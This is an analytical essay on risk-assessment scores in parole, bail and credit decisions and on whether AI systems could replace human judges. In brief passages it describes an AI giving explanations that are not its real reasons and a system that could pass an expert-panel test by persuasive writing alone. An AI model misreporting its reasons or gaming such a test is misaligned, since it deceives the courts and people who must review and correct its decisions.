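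The model assumes that the caseworker always knows how much an override would gain and never makes things worse. Such a caseworker would do at least as well with no limit, so the model is weak support for a cap. It includes a limit because places are scarce and managers object to too many exceptions. The case for capping parole officers' overrides rests instead on evidence that these overrides usually make predictions worse. But a cap can't make officers choose the right cases. An officer who is sure that every sex offender is dangerous might use the whole allowance on sex offenders.

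A cap on overrides is also unfair to anyone whose case comes up late. A prisoner who has had a disabling stroke should not have to stay in prison because the board used its last override in October. And a uniform cap would restrict the roughly 10% of judges in the mid-Atlantic study who predicted better than the tool.

Many of the strongest cases for an exception don't need an override. If a defendant missed court because he was in jail elsewhere, a clerk can confirm it, remove the missed date and recalculate the score. This corrects the mistake without letting anyone reweigh the rest of the file, and it leaves a record, unlike the informal adjustments that officers described to Riley.

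An agency could require an official who cites a fact outside the formula, such as the stroke, to name it and show proof. Supervisors already approve federal overrides, and officers must justify the discretionary ones, but "substance abuse" evidently counts as a justification. A stricter agency would track how often the tool was wrong when officers gave each reason, and would stop accepting reasons that failed the break-even test. Probation agencies could do this fairly easily, because most of the people they supervise are free and any new arrest will show up in the records. Because of selective labels, a parole board could check only the overrides that released a prisoner.

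## Where a score does decide, and what made the difference

Since August 2024, Louisiana's parole board has had to refuse parole to almost anyone a computerized tool called TIGER does not rate as low-risk. A few other agencies and most consumer lenders also base decisions entirely or almost entirely on a score, though better prediction was rarely the reason.

### Louisiana's parole rule

TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Researchers at Louisiana State University developed it with the state's corrections department, using the records of more than 100,000 people released over 15 years. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that the aim was to direct counselling, therapy and job training to the prisoners most likely to return to prison.

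The parole board began considering TIGER scores in 2018, and at first they helped people get out. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) explains that an older 13-question tool had rated most prisoners medium-risk, which gave the board little reason to release them. TIGER rated most of them towards the low end of the risk scale, and students at the university's law clinic cited good scores for their clients. LSU put TIGER's accuracy at 80% or more, compared with 62% for the older tool, but didn't explain how it measured accuracy. If accuracy meant the share of correct predictions, the older tool was hardly better than predicting that nobody would return to prison, which would have been right about 58% of the time.

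Most of TIGER's inputs are facts a prisoner cannot change, such as his crimes, his work history, his age at first arrest and whether he has ever had parole revoked. Nothing he has done in prison to reform improves his score.

Calvin Alexander, a 70-year-old who is nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing in September 2024, prison officials wrote that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Past parole violations count heavily in the score, and he had once broken parole by drinking and staying out after curfew. His age and health might have persuaded a board that the score overstated his risk, but the board could not hear his case. About 13,000 people,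 nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high scores, although not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole.

The score already had some legal force before 2024. A three-member panel could grant parole by two votes to one if the prisoner met several conditions, including a low-risk rating. Otherwise the vote generally had to be unanimous. A unanimous panel could still parole a prisoner with a moderate score, as one did in 2021 for Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating as Alexander and a similar record. Nearly four years later, Allen was working as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole.

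Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) removed that override by requiring both a low-risk rating and a unanimous vote. It also requires three years without a major disciplinary offence, up from one. A moderate or high score now rules a prisoner out, while a low score only gets them a hearing, at which the board is still free to refuse.

### How much of the fall in parole the score explains

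In the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, the board held 1,785 hearings and paroled 858 people. In his first two years it held 714 and paroled 185, according to a later ProPublica analysis with the local outlet Verite News. Hearings fell by 60% and paroles by 78%, but the score rule was in force for only the last 17 of Landry's first 24 months.

Much of the fall came before the rule took effect. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records 71 paroles in 2024 and 114 in 2025. Even if the board granted all 71 before the rule began in August 2024, that would be about ten a month, compared with 32 a month in 2023. Paroles then rose in 2025, the first full year under the rule. The board may have started turning away higher-risk prisoners after Landry signed the law in March 2024, but his influence as the new governor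 is at least as likely an explanation, since he appointed five of the board's seven members.

The share of hearings that ended in parole also fell, from 48% to 26%, which points to the stricter members and the unanimous vote. Hearing only from low-risk prisoners should have raised that share if the board had previously favoured them. At the old 48% rate, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases, so the fall in hearings accounts for roughly three-quarters of the drop in paroles, and the lower rate of granting parole accounts for the rest.

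The score can explain only part of the fall in hearings. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores between August 1 and December 13, 2024, or about 16 a month. Hearings fell by an average of about 45 a month between the two periods, so these cancellations would account for roughly a third of the decline, not counting people whose hearings the board never scheduled. Parole was already shrinking before Landry. Grants fell 59% between 2019 and 2022, according to a Prison Policy Initiative study reported by WWNO (2023). The board's director attributes some of the later decline to earlier reforms, which had already released many people with easier cases and left a higher share of prisoners convicted of violent crimes.

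A separate 2024 law abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after August 1 of that year. It will eventually matter more than the score rule, but few of the people it covers would have been eligible for parole by the end of 2025.

The score only delays early release for some of the prisoners it bars from parole, because state law requires their release once they have earned enough time off for good behaviour. The board now reviews their risk information to decide what conditions to attach to their release.

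The rule has remained in place through two more years of lawmaking. In 2025 the legislature extended the three-year disciplinary requirement to other kinds of parole and did not change the score requirement. Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026) shows that it also kept the low-risk condition when it made minor revisions to the rules for people imprisoned as juveniles. Even Louisiana Legislature's *HB 491* (2026), a bill to open parole to more people serving life sentences, included the same condition.

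No court appears to have ruled on the score requirement, but legal scholars, including Sonja Starr, have suggested that it may violate the constitutional ban on increasing punishment retroactively. In a similar case, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana upheld changes to the state's clemency rules because their effect on a prisoner's release was too speculative, according to Prison Legal News' *Fifth Circuit Holds Louisiana Commutation Changes Not Ex Post Facto*. But the same court held that a stricter voting rule for parole in Texas might be unconstitutional for people who had committed their crimes before the change, according to Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation*. Alexander would have a more direct complaint than the prisoners in those cases, because the score reduced his chance of parole to zero.

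### Federal early-release credits

Congress gave a score a similar role in federal prisons, but allowed exceptions. Under the First Step Act of 2018, eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes or activities, or 15 days if they have kept a minimum or low risk rating over two assessments. A year of participation earns about four months of credit, or six at the higher rate. Prisoners can use the credits to move sooner to a halfway house or home confinement, or to begin supervised release up to a year early. Many serious offences make a prisoner ineligible.

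A tool called PATTERN rates each prisoner's risk as minimum, low, medium or high. People at medium or high risk can earn credits but ordinarily can't use them. They can petition the warden for a transfer, which the warden may approve after finding that the prisoner would not endanger society, has made a good-faith effort to lower his risk and is unlikely to reoffend. The First Step Act gives wardens no matching power to withhold credits from a low-risk prisoner whose score they distrust. PATTERN counts behaviour in prison and completed programmes as well as age and criminal record, so a prisoner has some chance of improving his rating.

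PATTERN's accuracy can't have persuaded Congress to give it this authority, because the tool did not exist yet. The Act ordered the attorney general to develop a risk assessment system within 210 days.

### Spain's VioGén system

Spanish police seldom change the risk levels assigned by VioGén, the software they have used since 2007 to assess how likely a man who has abused his partner or former partner is to attack her again. An officer fills in a questionnaire after the woman reports him, and the level the software assigns determines the minimum protection she receives. The officer can raise the level but not lower it. In a 2022 audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the automatic level in about 95% of cases.

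By contrast, judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study overrode 54% of recommendations to detain. The Spanish figure may exaggerate how much officers defer to the software, because they enter the answers it scores and could change those instead of overriding the result, as some pretrial officers in Virginia did. Officers can also only raise the risk level, not lower it. Raising it commits colleagues to more protection work, while accepting it lets the officer move on to the next case, so officers may rarely override the software even when they have doubts.

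### Software in Michigan and Polish prisons

Michigan is about to try a score for assigning prisoners to security levels, a decision that draws much less public attention than parole. In each prison, a staff committee chosen by the warden assigns each prisoner to one of five levels, which affects where he lives and which programmes he can join. A pilot in several men's prisons, due to start in December 2026, will give the committees software from the nonprofit Recidiviz. According to the Bulgarian news report *Затворите в САЩ поверяват оценката на затворниците на AI* (Dir.bg), the corrections department said in a statement that the purpose is "optimizing" where it houses prisoners, and claimed an improvement of about 30% in predicting violence.

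It is unclear how the department arrived at that figure. Suppose committees now identify 20 of every 100 prisoners who will become violent. Identifying 30% more would bring the total to 26, but cutting the 80 they miss by 30% would bring it to 44. Neither figure would show how many peaceful prisoners the software wrongly flags. It is also not yet known whether committees will treat the result as advice or simply adopt it.

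Poland has changed how it forecasts whether prisoners will reoffend, but people still make the decisions. Courts and prison governors rely on a forecast that an educator on the prison staff used to write, and its quality depended on the educator's experience and available time. For more than a year, prisons have been introducing a system called PSORR, which combines independent answers from an educator, a psychologist and a security officer. It covers fixed facts, such as earlier convictions, and things that can change, such as finances and addiction. It expresses the risk on a scale from 20% to 100%.

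The result affects passes, outside work and parole, but it does not bind a court. Tomasz Huminiak, a judge who handles prison cases in Opole, told the newspaper Rzeczpospolita that he often finds the written part of the report more useful than the percentage. He would give a job offer great weight for a man imprisoned for not paying child support, but much less for one who had insulted an officer. A formula could include that distinction, but Huminiak says PSORR does not.

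In December 2025 the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights asked the justice ministry for the program's code, the weights it gives each factor and its error rates. The ministry did not provide them, and in late July 2026 the foundation filed a complaint in court. The ministry had introduced the program without publishing any evidence of its accuracy.

### Consumer credit

Lenders have handed far more decisions to scores than public agencies have. Loan officers used to interview applicants and judge their character. In the United States, the general-purpose FICO credit score came out in 1989, and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac introduced software to assess home loans in the mid-1990s. Many lenders now accept or refuse routine applications without anyone reading them, though staff still handle unusual ones.

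Accuracy mattered more here than in the prison cases. A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, often finds out within months, and can compare the losses under different scoring rules. In a 2002 study of mortgages, Gates, Perry and Zorn found that Freddie Mac's software predicted default better than human underwriters and would have approved more borrowers. But that study appeared years after the software came into use, and speed and lower staff costs were also good reasons to adopt it.

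Lenders have the selective labels problem too, since they don't see whether the people they refuse would have repaid. But a lender that refuses too many good borrowers loses profit, so it has a reason to test its cut-offs by lending to some people just below them. A parole board gains nothing comparable from releasing more people. An applicant refused by one bank can also try another.

### What moved the decision to the score

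The table compares how far each system has displaced human judgment and what part evidence of accuracy played.

| System | What the score does | Who can depart from it | Role of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIGER | Rules out parole if moderate or high | Nobody | The tool was already in use when its authority grew |
| PATTERN | Determines who can use credits | The warden, in the prisoner's favour | Congress acted before the tool existed |
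| VioGén | Sets minimum protection | The officer, upwards only | Not clearly decisive |
| Michigan pilot | Helps set security levels | Probably the staff committee | The department claims a gain of about 30% |
| PSORR | Supplies a forecast | The court or prison governor | The ministry has not released error rates |
| Credit scoring | Settles most routine applications | Lending staff, in exceptional cases | Important, along with speed and cost |

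The number of cases explains some of the difference. A bank can't interview everyone who wants a credit card, and the disability agency in *Heckler v. Campbell* could not easily call an expert for each of its millions of claims. But Louisiana's board was holding only about 17 hearings a week before Landry took office. The law's sponsor, Senator Patrick McMath, said that hopeless applications were delaying deserving ones, yet the number of cases the board heard had fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

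Saving money doesn't explain Louisiana's law either. Keeping someone in a state prison costs about $37,000 a year, compared with $2,200 for parole supervision. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports that the legislature increased the corrections budget to $816.8 million for the 2027 fiscal year, although raises for guards and other policies account for some of the increase.

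Fear of blame fits Louisiana better. Wrongly rating a prisoner moderate risk hurts him and his family, while the legislature left the politically riskier decision, to release someone, to a human vote. PATTERN is a counterexample, because a low rating helps a prisoner leave early and any crime he then commits will be public. Congress limited that risk by excluding people convicted of many serious offences and supervising those released early, but it accepted some risk of blame to encourage rehabilitation.

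Where a score has real force, someone with authority over the person making the decision wanted a particular result and could write it as a rule. Landry and his allies wanted fewer paroles, Congress wanted to reward low-risk prisoners who took part in programmes, Spain's interior ministry wanted a minimum level of protection, and banks wanted profitable loans. Parole board members had not asked to give up their discretion. Three who had served under earlier governors told ProPublica they did not object to TIGER as one factor among many, and one, Keith Jones, asked why the state would still have a parole board if a score could overrule it.

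## Would superhuman AI performance be enough?

Today's risk tools do somewhat better than officials in some studies and worse in others, so we can't tell from these results how officials would treat a system that clearly outperformed them. The rival explanations lead to different expectations about how they would respond.

| Why people keep the decision | What should happen if AI clearly does better |
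| --- | --- |
| They overrate their own judgment | Insistence on a person weakens, perhaps slowly, because people forgive their own mistakes more easily than a machine's |
| The gain in accuracy is too small | Insistence weakens, first where the gain is largest |
| A public decision is more than a prediction | People keep sentencing and probably parole, but have less reason to keep bail |
| Someone must take the blame | A person still signs, but takes a bigger risk by overriding the system |
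| The law requires a person | Little changes until courts or lawmakers change the rule |

If a large, well-publicized gain in accuracy changed nothing, the first two explanations would be less plausible. It would be harder to tell whether people still made the decisions because this made them legitimate or because it provided someone to blame. One clue would be how officials used the time the system saved them. If their role was to show mercy or give a fair hearing, they would still listen to people and sometimes depart from the forecast. If it was to take the blame, they would only need to sign off on the forecast.

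### What a language model adds

Burgess's parole table and the PSA use a few facts that staff have already coded. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a whole case file, including witness statements and the hearing transcript. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, this moves facts from *U*, the judge's private information, to *X*, the recorded facts a tool can use. For example, a language model could read the new allegation that Colorado's child welfare score left out. It could also find a note in a bail file that the defendant missed court because he was in jail elsewhere. Officials have fewer sound reasons to override a system that can read more of the case file.

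Even a superhuman system would lack some private information, because it can read only what someone has recorded. Officials who wanted to keep control would also have a reason not to record their best information.

A language model can also provide something like a hearing, in which a prisoner gives his side of the story and receives answers to his arguments and written reasons for the decision. Hearings and understandable decisions made algorithms seem fairer in experiments, so providing them could weaken the objection that a machine's decision isn't legitimate.

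But the reasons an AI system gives for a decision may not be the real ones. The legal scholar Eric Posner made this point in an April 2026 lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* If a system refused a prisoner parole because of where he planned to live, but wrote an explanation about his disciplinary record, he could disprove the whole explanation on appeal without addressing the actual reason for the refusal.

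Better reading of case files also won't reveal events that haven't happened yet. Whether a parolee commits a crime depends partly on whether he keeps his job and whom he meets, which no file can show on the day of his hearing. If such outcomes are hard for any system to predict, the best possible tool might be only modestly more accurate than a parole board. Officials would still see people it had rated safe commit crimes, and such visible mistakes tend to turn people against an algorithm.

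### Experiments with AI judges

Judges also decide many questions that involve no forecast, and researchers have begun to give such questions to language models. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had tried on 31 US federal judges. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o, which was made by OpenAI. The appeal had four versions, which varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like a judge, with little success.

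In a further experiment, judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules without error. In a passage quoted in a discussion on the forum Hacker News, the paper defines an error as a departure from the law, but concedes that where the law is a flexible standard, a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using discretion that the standard allows.

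Language models seem to have difficulty balancing a legal rule against what seems just in a particular case. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The human participants balanced the two. According to a summary from Bar-Ilan University, models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to do justice tended to disregard the law. Asking them for reasons or showing them precedents made little difference. Some prompts made them less rigid, but they remained much more rigid than people.

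Language models do better at judging what is reasonable, a question that arises in much of the law. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with human participants on 25 such questions. The models' answers generally tracked the human ones, but they varied less and tended to be more favourable to the government and corporations.

That bias matters in criminal cases, where the government is one of the parties. A judge who slightly favours the government affects only their own cases, and a colleague or an appeals court may lean the other way. If every court used the same model, its bias would affect every case, and an appeal to another copy of the model would not remove it. In Kahneman and his co-authors' terms, the model would have less noise but might have more bias.

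Fluent writing can also hide poor reasoning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. On average they got 72% of the facts right but less than 40% of the legal reasoning, though newer models may well do better. The human examiners said of one answer that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another language model also graded the answers, and its marks differed substantially from the examiners', which is a reason not to let one AI system certify another.

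### What "better" means when nobody can check the outcome

Researchers can check a bail forecast against what the defendant does if the judge releases him, but nothing that happens after a burglar is sentenced shows that he deserved two years rather than three. A claim that AI is better at sentencing therefore needs another standard, and the choice of standard can decide the result in advance. If the standard is agreement with human judges, AI can match them but never surpass them. If it is consistency, AI will probably surpass them easily, even if its sentences are consistently wrong.

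Following the law more closely may not make an AI a better judge. Posner and Saran point out that GPT-4o followed the law more closely but decided like students whom few people would consider qualified for the bench, and they ask whether this made it a better judge or a worse one. They think the answer may depend less on technical progress than on questions about the nature of law that scholars have argued over for centuries. Kieffaber (2026), responding to lawyers who want judges above all to be predictable, argues that anyone who values predictability alone has no ground for objecting to an AI judge.

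In *Chief Justice Robots*, a 2019 draft, the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed judging AI systems by the quality of their written opinions. An AI system and, say, ten ordinary judges would each write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would read the opinions without knowing who had written which. The AI system would pass if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average judge's. It would not need to match the best judges, because courts cannot fill every seat with them.

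An AI judge of this kind would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, estimate how persuasive each one was, and adopt the one it rated highest. If it expected its opinion upholding a conviction to persuade seven experts in ten and its opinion overturning it to persuade four, it would uphold the conviction. For questions of fact, Volokh would use a different test, in which the AI and several judges watch recorded testimony from cases where the truth is known. The AI would pass if it did at least as well as the judges.

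Volokh would introduce such systems gradually, first having them draft opinions for judges to review. If judges almost never needed to change the drafts, courts could "promote" the system to decide cases itself, as a law firm makes an associate a partner once nobody needs to check her work. He thinks replacing federal judges would, and should, require a constitutional amendment.

Volokh considers the objection that an AI system's stated reasons may not be its real ones. He replies that judges often don't know why they reached a conclusion either, and find their reasons afterwards. People would have no reason to trust an AI judge's character, so it would have to justify every ruling in writing. A defendant might then get a fuller explanation than many judges give.

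The proposal's weakness is that the panel might reward good writing rather than good decisions. Volokh expects retired judges to resist manipulation because they have spent decades listening to lawyers. But suppose a system could write an opinion for either side that would persuade nine in ten experts who read only that opinion. It would pass the test easily, even though the panel would have been almost as happy with the opposite result. Human contestants might have argued for the other side, but their opinions could lose because they were less well written. A stricter test would also show the panel the system's own best opinion for the opposite result and ask which result was right.

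*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) rejects the idea behind the test. It argues that any person or computer can put words on a page, but that making them a legitimate act of legal interpretation takes something more, which supporters of language models have not plausibly explained. Volokh would presumably answer that the something more is whatever persuades the experts. That answer works if courts exist to produce sound results, but not if, as De Oliveira thinks, a court's authority depends on a human judge who wrote the reasons and can defend them.

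Promoting an AI system to judge also assumes that the system will stay the same. In *What Happens When 'Your Honor' Is a Robot?*, published in *The Nation*, Mystal (2026) objects that private companies could secretly adjust an AI judge whenever they disliked its decisions, and that nobody could examine its reasoning on appeal. Human judges change too, but no company can change all of them overnight. Courts would need to control the updates and repeat the test after each one. Volokh himself thinks the most serious practical concerns are hacking and people learning to exploit a system's glitches.

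### Objections that better performance would not answer

Jonathan Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, wrote in June 2026 that AI can help judges manage large amounts of material but should never replace them. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports his main reasons. He argues that AI cannot empathize with people and "their failings and their follies", and he thinks impressions and moral and emotional responses are an important part of judging. He also thinks people will accept an adverse decision more readily from a human being.

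Volokh lists sympathy for litigants with touching but legally irrelevant life stories among the prejudices that AI judges could avoid. Sumption could therefore see the sympathy that influenced the federal judges in the war crimes experiment as a strength, while Volokh could see it as a fault, and more experiments of that kind could not settle which it is. The answer probably depends on the decision. Sumption's view fits sentencing, where the law often allows mercy, but it fits less well where a judge may legally consider only whether a defendant will return to court.

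His claim about public acceptance is easier to test, and the experiments on perceived fairness partly support it. Those experiments give a reason to keep a judge involved, but they don't show that the judge has to do much.

In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, a 2025 report to the UN General Assembly, Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, takes the view that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human judge". The UN's Human Rights Committee treats the right to such a tribunal as absolute. If Satterthwaite is right, a country could not lawfully replace its judges with an AI system, however well it performed.

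Her report states that reading with little argument, and UN rapporteurs cannot bind governments. The instruments it cites do not obviously settle whether a judge must be human, since their drafters had no reason to consider the question. The right also concerns tribunals, so it may offer little protection against an automated decision by a child welfare hotline.

Satterthwaite makes a more practical argument about power. A few countries and companies control the most advanced AI systems, and she repeats the UN Secretary-General's warning that governments or companies could influence judges through the design of the systems judges use. A more capable system would not reduce that danger and might increase it, because judges would find it harder to notice that something was wrong.

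### Court rules and decisions by consent

In a 2023 UNESCO survey that Satterthwaite cites, up to 44% of people working in justice systems had used AI for work, but only 9% said their organization had issued guidelines. UNESCO published its own guidelines in December 2025. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*, they contain 15 principles, with recommendations for courts and for individual judges, and emphasize human oversight. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* says they place human judgment "at the centre of judicial decision-making".

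National rules are similar. Paraguay's Supreme Court, whose AI policy UNESCO helped to draft, allows AI only as a support tool and requires disclosure when it influences a case, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*. Under Canadian guidelines, judges should never delegate their decision-making authority to AI, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*. In the United States, a federal appeals court wrote in a footnote about a trial judge's use of AI that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", as quoted in LegalTech Monitor's *In Opinion Footnote, 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judge's AI Use* (2026). A ban on delegation stays in force as AI improves unless someone repeals it.

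Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, would allow AI to decide some cases. In a speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2025), he predicted that machine decisions would soon be at least as reliable as human ones in many areas. He suggested that people claiming injury damages might prefer an immediate figure from an AI system to waiting two years for a similar one from a judge. But he would keep human judges central to decisions that deeply affect people's lives, as New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) reports. In the same February 2026 remarks, he called for urgent answers about which decisions only humans should make and when people should be able to consent to a machine's.

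By August his position depended on consent. In his Sydney lecture, he called it essential to the rule of law to resist autonomous decisions by machines "without the fully informed consent of the parties" (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026).

Arbitration is the obvious place to start, because the parties already agree to have someone other than a judge decide. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform intended to make decisions faster and much cheaper. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, is working on such an AI decision-maker. Volokh had suggested testing AI in arbitration, where consumer groups and businesses could agree on a set of test cases and acceptable results, and approve an AI arbitrator that reached them. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat proposes testing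 AI in minor court cases, and says he would happily have let a "judge-bot" decide his traffic ticket.

Consent is much less useful for decisions by parole boards and child welfare agencies. A prisoner who must choose between an AI decision tomorrow and a hearing in eight months isn't choosing freely, and the people a parolee might harm don't get to choose. A young child can't consent to let a machine decide whether to investigate a report of abuse. Success in arbitration would show that AI can settle disputes about money to the parties' satisfaction, but it wouldn't show that AI should decide who stays in prison.

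### How a human decision could become a formality

People could also lose control of decisions without anyone changing the law. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, an April speech to Scottish judges, Vos (2026) predicted that judges would use AI in every part of their work. He said "basic economics" made it inevitable that machines would inform or direct routine decisions, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Routine judicial decision-making "will be informed or directed by machines"*. He has also admitted that the line between machine-assisted and machine-made decisions is hard to draw. In remarks reported in Legal Futures' *Vos: Humans "likely to accept" AI judges for small disputes*, he said that if a judge has 1,000 decisions to review, pressure of time and money will "inevitably lead to judicial approval of the machine's recommendations".

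Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 routine decisions and gets 20 of them wrong. A judge who spends half an hour on each draft needs 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. If she catches half of the mistakes, she spends 50 hours for each one she corrects. At two minutes per draft, she would finish in less than a working week. A court with a long backlog will find it hard to justify half-hour reviews, especially after a few months of finding almost no mistakes.

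Careful checking might not even make the decisions more accurate. If the judge also wrongly changes 1% of the 980 correct drafts, she adds about ten mistakes, which cancels out the ten she corrected. A more accurate system leaves fewer mistakes to find, so a reviewer has to be more selective to do more good than harm. A superhuman system would therefore weaken the usual argument for human review, which is that people catch the machine's mistakes.

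American bail judges have not become this deferential, and those in Utah and the mid-Atlantic city often overrode their tools. But a risk score saves a bail judge little work, because she has to make the decision either way. A judge who rejects a drafted judgment has to write another, so it is easier to agree with the draft. Judges may treat drafts more like Spanish police treat the ratings from the VioGén system, which they rarely change.

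Satterthwaite relays a warning that judges may also face reprisals for departing from a system's recommendations. Her report cites UNESCO's concern that judges who accept AI-based decisions uncritically may come to explain why they did not follow the system, rather than why the decision is right. Judges who agreed with the system would then have little to explain. New judges who had never worked without drafts might be less able to notice a bad one.

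*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of judging in which AI helps write the opinion while the judge keeps "ultimate epistemic control and responsibility". With a heavy caseload, the judge could remain responsible for every decision that carried her name but control only the few she had time to think about. That would satisfy Virginia's requirement of human involvement and give the public someone to blame. In Europe, the SCHUFA judgment might lead a court to treat such decisions as automated, but someone would first have to show how heavily the judge relied on the drafts.

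A high rate of agreement between judges and the system would be difficult to interpret, because it could mean either that the system was excellent or that the judges had stopped reading its drafts. A court could find out by occasionally giving judges drafts with deliberate mistakes and stopping any signed decision before it took effect. If judges signed most of those drafts, the system would already be deciding the cases.
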